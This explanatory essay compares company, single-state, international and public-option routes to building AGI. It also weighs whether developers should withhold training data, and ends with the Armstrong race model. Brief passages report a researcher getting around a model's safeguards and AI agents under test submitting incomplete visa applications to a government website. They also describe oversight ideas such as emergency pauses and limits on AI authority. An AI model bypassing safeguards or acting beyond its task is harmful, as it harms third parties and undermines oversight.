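# Public versus private development of AGI, and whether training data should be withheld

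## What do "public" and "private" mean here, and what can a developer withhold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions differ. People disagree about who should build it: companies, one state, several states together, or anyone who wants to, working in the open. They also disagree about whether developers should be allowed to keep their training data secret. Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which an AI model learns. Both disputes affect who can own, see and check the most powerful AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and mainly from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

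### From raw text to a running service

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage produces something they can publish or withhold. Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, is a convenient example because its makers documented the whole process.

The Apertus developers took text mostly from existing web crawls and filtered it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes dropping pages whose owners had opted out through robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated visitors it refuses. The developers applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls too, and removed toxic text and personal information. They then trained the models on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages.

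In pretraining, the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions are slightly better. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, and its makers used up to 4,096 graphics processors to train it. A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant until it is post-trained. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training version 1.5 by fine-tuning it on worked examples, rewarding answers that a program can verify, and training it on pairs of better and worse replies.

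Each of those steps needs its own data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how openness affects the security of language models, includes in training data the initial web text, the preference pairs, the practice environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any text written by another model. So a developer that publishes its web corpus may still withhold the material that shaped how the model behaves. When training ends, the developer loads the weights onto servers and offers the model as a service, through an app or an interface that other programs can call.

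Zingg and colleagues sort what a developer can release into weights, data and pipeline (the code and documentation for processing, training and testing). A developer can release any combination of these, but most models come in one of three forms. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, code and either the training data or enough information to rebuild it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) extends the closed end of this range to systems that a company uses only internally. It also treats the release of weights as irreversible, since people who have downloaded them can copy, alter and share them without the developer's knowledge.

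### Public ownership and public access

People who ask for "public" AI may want a government to own, run or pay for it, or they may want it open to everyone. Ownership and openness are separate, since a company can release its model's weights and a government can keep its own secret. A "public company" with listed shares counts as private here. The following grid crosses ownership with openness.

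| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private** | OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus, Google's Gemini 3 | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Mistral Large 3 | OLMo (Ai2), Pythia (EleutherAI) |
| **Government-owned or funded** | A secret state project (proposed) | Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) | Apertus (Switzerland) |

The private examples follow the classification by Zingg and colleagues. Ai2 and EleutherAI are non-profit organisations. There is no known example of a secret state project. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. A project of that kind would release neither weights nor data, and might not disclose that a model existed.

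A government can control who uses a private company's models without taking ownership of it, so ownership determines less than the grid suggests. In June 2026, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the US administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from using its two strongest models, and the company took both offline because screening users was difficult. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for its newest model.

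Fully open models have a different limit. Xu and colleagues concede that they still trail open-weight models in capability, and that the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces. Apertus shows that public institutions can publish an entire model at a respectable scale, but nobody has yet done this with a frontier model.

### How much of the data a developer can show

A developer either releases a model's weights or doesn't, but it can disclose training data to varying degrees, starting from nothing or almost nothing. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that open-weight developers often reveal little about their data beyond the token count. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) supports that complaint. It checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria on pretraining, taken from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency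 Index. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 met the criterion for disclosing the size of the corpus, five met the criterion for disclosing how the developer acquired it, and none met the criterion for disclosing its make-up by subject. The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points out of 24, against 16.07 for the 14 entries that outsiders could largely reproduce. Part of that gap results from the method, because releasing data and code counted towards both membership of the second group and the score.

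A general summary comes next, describing what kinds of material went into the training data and roughly where it came from. California and the European Union now require developers to publish one, and the makers of Apertus published theirs using the EU's template. A novelist may learn from a summary that a model was trained on books, but the developer need not disclose whether hers were included.

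A list of sources names the datasets or web addresses. Meta's report on the first Llama model came close to this, naming sources and the proportion of each. Islam and Zaman found that Meta's later reports gave broader descriptions or proportions by category. Many lists include Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but the name alone doesn't show which pages the developer kept or what it did to them. Lists of links also go out of date. Zingg and colleagues cite RedPajama Books, a collection that disappeared after others had linked to it, and Finnish news archives whose licence changed.

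A searchable index would let an outsider, such as the novelist, enter a passage and learn whether the corpus contains it, without receiving the corpus. A developer can also show the full data to auditors or a regulator confidentially. That step is hard to place on the scale, since a few people see everything and the public sees no more than before. None of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for external access to data. Even the 14 reproducible entries failed it, so the result probably reflects a demanding criterion as well as developers restricting access.

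The most open option is to release the full corpus. Xu and colleagues say that anyone can download every dataset behind Apertus 1.5, with exact versions and licences. Some developers publish only most of their data and still call it open. If another company's closed model wrote part of a corpus, that model's training data remains unknown even if the corpus is published in full.

Developers' scores on this scale often fall from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases within model families and found that disclosure scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The score for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, fell from 6 points to 3.

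### Why most "open" models come without their data

Open weights are common. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* cites a French catalogue of 648 language models, of which 310 are open-weight and 241 are closed. Open data is rare, and much of the reason is legal. Developers build their corpora largely by scraping the internet, so the corpora contain copyrighted work and personal details. Anyone can search a published corpus for their own work and go to court, whereas a claimant has to use harder means to prove what is in a withheld one. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives the example of the Pile, the open dataset behind the Pythia models, which went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. The same post raises the suspicion that closed developers trained on the same material and notes that this would cost much more to prove, so on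 this account a developer is legally safer if it hides its sources.

EU copyright law also permits developers to train on some works without permitting them to distribute copies, as the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out. Owners of licensed data are unlikely to let a developer publish it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that most of the powerful "open" models come from private companies. These companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that researchers can understand and adapt a model better when its data, code and documentation are released with the weights.

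### What the Open Source Initiative asks for

Whether a model can be called "open source" if its training data is hidden matters legally and financially, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some of its duties. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, which requires access to the form a developer would prefer to modify, such as the source code in ordinary software. For a machine-learning system, the definition requires the weights, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

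To provide data information, a developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was obtained, selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list all the data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. Most open-weight models fall well short of this. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, when volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, acceptable legal terms or both.

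It is unclear whether a developer ever has to hand over the data itself. The definition refers to descriptions and listings, and Clubic reads it as not obliging anyone to publish a dataset. But the Initiative says in its own answers that data which others may lawfully copy and reshare "must be shared". A developer who would rather describe such data than share it can cite the definition.

Critics objected at once. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) argued on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, that the public cannot reproduce a system's development without its training sets. He accused the Initiative of fitting its definition to existing systems, to the benefit of the companies that owned them. He thought the right rule would take a decade to find and wanted the Initiative to publish recommendations in the meantime. The Free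 Software Foundation, an older campaigning body, goes further, holding that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data is. FOSS Force (2025) reports that the Foundation thinks using a system trained on medical records might be ethically excusable, but would still count the system as nonfree.

Both organisations accept that some data should stay private. The Foundation excuses developers who withhold such data but still denies their systems its label, whereas the Open Source Initiative defines its label to include them. The Initiative argues that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data, and that engineers who modify a model do not necessarily work from its original dataset. Its volunteers had ranked the training and processing code as more important than the data for modifying a model. It also asked whether a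 model whose dataset was legal only in Japan would be open source only there.

The argument is good when applied to modifying a model, but weaker when applied to studying one, which is also among the four freedoms. The Initiative itself acknowledges that training data is important for study. Zingg and colleagues, who are concerned with inspection, consider the looser approach insufficient.

Governments have since tried to ease the dispute by adding more labels. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), the group of seven large advanced economies, adopted a non-binding scale with four labels. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the full training data. "Open Source AI" may omit data that is legally or technically impossible to share, but must supply data information instead. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them under an open-source licence, and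 "Weights Available AI" is the same with restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative helped to draft the text and acknowledges that the text allows fewer exceptions on data than the Initiative's own definition does. The Initiative had earlier insisted that a system either is open source or is not, whereas the G7 ministers, like Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, treat openness as a matter of degree. Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, two early critics of the Initiative's definition, told FOSS Force almost a year after its release that they had not changed their minds.

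### Keeping material from the model

"Withholding training data" can also mean leaving material out of the training set so that the model never learns from it. A developer might do this to respect an owner's refusal, to protect people's privacy or, as some propose, to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's reach. This choice is separate from whether to keep the data secret. A company can train on everything it finds and publish none of it. The Apertus developers, by contrast, left out personal details and the pages of owners who had opted out, then published their data-preparation scripts, where outsiders can read the rules used to exclude material.

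## Should companies, one state or several states build AGI?

Private companies build every publicly known frontier model. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international organisation, though one might exist in secret. Anyone who wants a different builder must settle who pays, who decides, who holds the weights, what makes safety rules binding and who shares the gains. The table gives typical answers for five arrangements.

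| | Who pays | Who decides | Who holds the weights | What makes safety rules binding | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competing companies** | Investors and customers | Each company, within the law | Each company | Regulators' powers to test, fine or block | Shareholders, customers, tax authorities |
| **Single state project** | Taxpayers | The government | The government | The project's own rules and any oversight by the legislature | Whoever the government chooses |
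| **International project** | Member states | Members, by vote | The joint organisation | Its treaty or charter | Member states |
| **Open Global Investment** | Shareholders worldwide | The company, with a host government that can block it | The company, perhaps in several countries | The host's laws, plus any international agreements | Shareholders worldwide and the host's treasury |
| **Public option** | Taxpayers | A public body | The public body, or everyone if it publishes them | Public rules for the public model; companies need separate regulation | Anyone who uses it |

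### Competing companies under regulation

Investors put up the money and hope to earn it back from customers. Each company's executives and board choose what to train and whom to sell it to, and the company keeps the weights unless it decides to release them. Several leading developers have stayed off the stock exchange. Bostrom explains that private investors had given them enough capital, and that a listing would require them to disclose sensitive plans and might weaken the founders' control. But Anthropic is now preparing a share offering that could raise more than $100 billion, according to press reports cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

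The economic case for private development is that rival firms usually make faster progress and charge lower prices than a single firm, so customers receive gains that a monopolist would have kept. Supporters also distrust state control. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth, and argues that the United States should reject them again. Private ownership also keeps the regulator separate from the developer. A government that owned the only developer would have to police itself, and stopping a product would mean admitting its own failure.

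Critics answer that competition discourages caution, because a company that tests its model for longer may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Common Dreams op-ed adds that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. With bills of that size, a company has a strong reason not to pause even if its own safety researchers ask it to. The op-ed also argues that the law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested on the understanding that insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims of an accident. Nobody could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, so it says that before any frontier developer sells shares to the public, Congress should set up licensing, independent testing and a legal power to halt development.

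None of that requires state ownership, which is the best reply available to defenders of private development. Legislators have begun to write such rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

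The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. It is a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal deployment (use within the company) and before public release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

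Australia is moving in the same direction. In November 2026 its government announced mandatory rules that would require frontier companies operating there to admit independent evaluators and report incidents promptly, as Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes. A parliamentary committee then recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. The committee also suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. A country in Australia's position can set conditions for entering its market but has little control over what a company trains or uses internally elsewhere.

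The American bills are not law, and the Australian rules still have to go through the legislative process. The choice between private and state development therefore often depends on whether people expect legislators to act in time. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, thinks the industry can regulate itself effectively if the government and other interested parties work with it.

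### How far Washington already directs the companies

On 2 June 2026 the US administration, without waiting for Congress, issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with developers before they released frontier models. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order that took its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces Lutnick's order to a researcher at Amazon who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, who feared that attackers could use the model to break into computer systems.

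Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any special technique. Anthropic complied anyway. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June his department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

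The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person could access the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick relied on two powers. The first lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, nobody had used the second power to cover every foreigner in the world before.

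Lutnick also treated remote use of a model as an export. In its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of software used over the internet, and a bill then before Congress would have granted the authority he assumed he had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

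OpenAI complied without receiving such a letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "on a customer by customer basis". Two White House offices had pressed for the phased release. OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, but Lutnick still called Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies agreed. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 20 vetted partners used the model until the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in early July. Altman wrote that customer-by-customer approval was not the long-term arrangement OpenAI wanted.

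Washington did not have to spend money or own shares to do any of this, which weakens the argument that only state ownership gives the public control. But both interventions restricted who could use finished models, and neither limited which models the companies could train. Within the companies, they restricted only Anthropic's foreign employees. The administration also improvised, so the companies could not predict what it would demand next. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect give the administration's existing approach a legal basis.

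On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls and outside audits. President Trump called the principles "morally binding", but they have no legal force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026 each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board will "aim" to have met to review compliance. A company that misses a date faces no penalty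 beyond embarrassment and whatever the administration might do informally.

The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to turn these promises into policy. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do.

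Clayton's priority is incident reporting. He told an interviewer that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he had in mind a case from between May and August 2026, when AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that developers are responsible when their products act this way, and the task force is considering whether to make reporting compulsory. Trahan objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as a way to coordinate investigations, prevent misuse of AI and support innovation.

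The Trump administration has also considered taking stakes in leading AI companies. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might do so, and in a later interview with TIME he again said "I might". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out. *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, adds that OpenAI had discussed a stake of 5 per cent. The precedent is the government's purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for embracing what they used to condemn.

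A government stake like the one in Intel would give taxpayers part of the profits but almost no say over safety. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions current proposals for a "golden share", which would give the government a veto when public safety is at risk, whatever its share of the profits. A government with a large ordinary stake might become a worse regulator, because every delay it imposed would lower the value of that stake.

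### A single state project

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a similar project earlier that year in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He pictured the leading companies working with the state, perhaps much as defence contractors do, and did not think the state would necessarily seize them outright.

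Calls for nationalisation have since come from the left as well. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published at the end of October, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be left in control of it while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. He and the Commission would both move control to the state, but for different reasons. A project set up to beat China would be secret and rushed, while Ackerman's worries about jobs and freedom suggest one that the public can watch and that might well move more slowly.

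Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how a state project could be made less dangerous, but takes no position on whether one is a good idea. She describes a legal route that does not require formal nationalisation. When national defence requires it, the president can use the Defense Production Act to make firms take on government work and to control how the market distributes the materials, services and facilities needed.

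If officials used the second power to reserve advanced chips and data centres for the government's project, no one else could carry out a frontier training run, even though the companies would still belong to their shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that this follows from a literal reading of the Act. Experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

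Taxpayers would fund the project. Anthropic's reported commitments alone come to about $52 billion a year, so a government would need far more to match several such companies, unless it made them pay part of the cost. In return, the government would hold the weights and decide who could use the model.

The best reason for a single project is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by RAND, a research organisation that works closely with the US government, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights. A single project would also remove the domestic rivals that might overtake it during a pause. Her seven safety features are largely meant to ensure that such a pause could happen.

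Staff would have to report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings would go through a dedicated channel. Her precedent is CRITIC, a US intelligence system for alerting the president, which in its first year cut the time urgent reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe, and a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let it continue.

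She also wants auditors inside the project and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Another group would track rival countries and prepare for crises such as the theft of the weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. One programme would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into chips. The project would also have a plan for automated research, with limits on how much authority AI systems receive as they take over more of the work. She wants the project's leaders to remain willing to abandon the race if they find that they cannot build AGI safely. This would be hard for officials whose task was to win the race, as the Commission wants.

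The main objection to a state project is that it would put AGI and the power to use force in the same hands, which could help a small group seize power. Secrecy makes this risk worse. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, as vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. Private developers can refuse government demands, a check that would be lost if the state owned the developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

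The research group Forethought weighed this danger against the benefits in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). It found the effect on racing unclear, because a merger would end competition among Western companies but a large American project might alarm China into moving faster. The effect on security was also uncertain, because one project is easier to guard than several but would attract heavier attacks. The clearest effect was that centralising would concentrate power, so Forethought tentatively opposed it, while stressing that the question was far from settled.

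Defenders of a state project can reply that a board, auditors and protected whistleblowers would restrain it. But those safeguards depend heavily on the government they are meant to restrain, and a president who wanted to go faster could pressure all of them. The reply is more convincing if Congress legislates before the project starts than if it tries to add a board afterwards.

Government also lacks the staff. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for companies, at salaries the civil service cannot match. The usual answer is to contract with the companies instead of hiring their employees, as the Manhattan Project did with firms such as DuPont. The Defense Production Act route would work similarly. But officials would then depend on contractors to tell them what the models could do, and they would still need enough experts of their own to check what they were told.

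### An international project, like CERN or Intelsat

Several countries could build AGI together to address the fear of one country having a monopoly on it. The two usual models are CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to build a global satellite network. Member states funded both organisations and took part in their decisions.

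CERN's members contribute according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Intelsat was closer to a business. Its members held shares, and their votes depended on how much they had invested and how heavily they used the network. Bostrom describes the compromises that made this acceptable, including a second chamber with one vote per country and supermajorities for certain decisions. The United States dominated at first, but other members gained influence over time and also received a financial return.

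For AGI, the difference between CERN's rules and Intelsat's matters most when members disagree about safety or money. Under CERN's rules, a group of small countries could outvote those paying most of the bill. Under Intelsat's, the largest investor would have the most say over when to pause and would take most of the profit. In either case, the joint organisation would hold the weights, and its treaty or charter would have to state which tests a model must pass and who could order a halt.

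An international project would give rival governments a reason to stop racing, since each would own part of the result and could see what the others were doing. Bostrom grants that it might be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to the great powers. He thinks it might also have a legitimacy that no company could match, because it may seem more appropriate for governments to bring about such a change together than for a corporation registered in a foreign country to do it.

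He has three main doubts. The first is secrecy. Physicists at CERN have little to hide, and its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results available. An AGI project would have to keep some of its work secret to prevent the theft of an unsafe model, yet it would employ people from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. The second is speed, because treaties take years to negotiate and the resulting body might be slower than a company. The third is scale. CERN's yearly budget is between one and two billion dollars, a few per cent of what Anthropic has reportedly committed to spend on computing in an average year.

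The third doubt seems to me the most serious, and it applies to any joint project that countries are free to stay out of. Setting up a joint project would not shut down other projects. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat with their own network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched national satellites.

Supporters reply that states could combine the project with a ban on frontier development outside it. That would work only if every capable country signed and allowed inspections. Bostrom sees little political will for this now, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" supports his view. Bostrom adds that governments willing to sign such a ban might also accept other arrangements, including a company in which they all held shares. He concedes that this may be wrong, since China might close its own projects for a joint organisation but not for an American corporation.

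### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's own proposal is for a company to develop AGI, with ownership open to investors worldwide. In the version he describes most fully, the company is a listed American corporation whose shares can be bought by people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including governments that the United States regards as rivals. A single country's holding might be capped, for example at 20 per cent. The US government would still set safety rules and could stop a product or shut down development. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom does not decide between one such company and several. A single company could pause more easily, while competition among several would reduce their profits.

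He argues that this could start immediately, because it relies on existing company law and property rights. It would also give powerful people in many countries a financial reason to protect the arrangement. He compares the fairness of the two approaches using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which means that even the stock market would spread AGI more evenly than an American state project.

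The comparison is weaker for control than for money. Bostrom allows for shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each, and suggests that founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would cast about 91 per cent of the votes. He gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely, but the people who control today's companies have a strong incentive to ask for such terms. He also accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but answers that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives.

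Whether foreign investors could trust the host country is a harder problem. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that the US government might restrict sales of advanced AI abroad, and the June 2026 order did so. A foreign shareholder in Anthropic would have kept a claim on the profits but lost the use of the models, and dividends would do little to compensate a government that fears falling behind militarily.

Bostrom replies that rivals would have even stronger reasons to build their own AGI if the alternative were an American state project, which would offer them neither profits nor votes. He also suggests ways to discourage broken promises, such as treaties and data centres in several countries. The most unusual is a shared switch. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With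 nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting this for a technology it considers vital to its defence, but without some such device investors would have to rely on its promises.

### A public option alongside the companies

A government can also build AI without owning or replacing private developers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier has argued for public models that are accountable to citizens and give people an alternative to corporate ones. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, argues on national-security grounds for public computing capacity and public models, so that the state does not depend on a few contractors. It would combine them with stricter regulation of private companies.

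Kim cites as a precedent the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company that the United States created in the 1930s. Congress had rejected Henry Ford's bid to take over a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River, and the Authority later expanded public control of hydroelectric power. Kim reports that advocates now want the government to do more to manage computing, electricity, data, and models for fields such as defence and nuclear fusion.

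Apertus is the nearest thing to a working example. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, so public money paid for most of what a company would have had to raise from investors. The institutions chose the training data. They also published the weights, so anyone can keep a copy and benefit from it, but the institutions cannot stop users from removing the safety measures.

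The attraction of a public model is independence. If a hospital or ministry runs one on its own machines, a foreign government cannot cut off its access by sending a letter to a company. Users of Fable 5 lost access that way in June 2026. Officials can also compare companies' prices and claims against a public model.

But Apertus trails the leading private models, and a public option on its budget would neither reach AGI first nor slow down whoever did. Its supporters can answer that it doesn't have to lead to be useful for public services, and that building it trains people who understand large models and don't work for the companies. Regulators need such people, and so would a state or international project. A public option makes most sense as an addition to regulation of the frontier companies, because on its own it leaves those companies in control of the most powerful systems.

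## Does openness make the race between developers more dangerous?

A developer that fears losing a race may release a model before making it safe. Openness could add to this danger because publishing methods, code or data helps rivals catch up, and publishing test results shows them how close they are. But openness can also spread safety techniques and give rivals less reason to fear each other's success.

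Much of the theory builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities.

### How the race model works

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team switches on an AI.

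A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

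Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They do this for three settings. With no information, teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

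The public setting is easy to work through for two teams. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by d, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Its own success is worth 1, so undercutting the leader gives it an expected value of just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It has no reason to undercut as long as

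s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The follower could win by dropping its safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would be no higher than the 0.3 it gets by letting the leader win (half of 0.6). If enmity rises to 1, the leader still wins, but it has to halve its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

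To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

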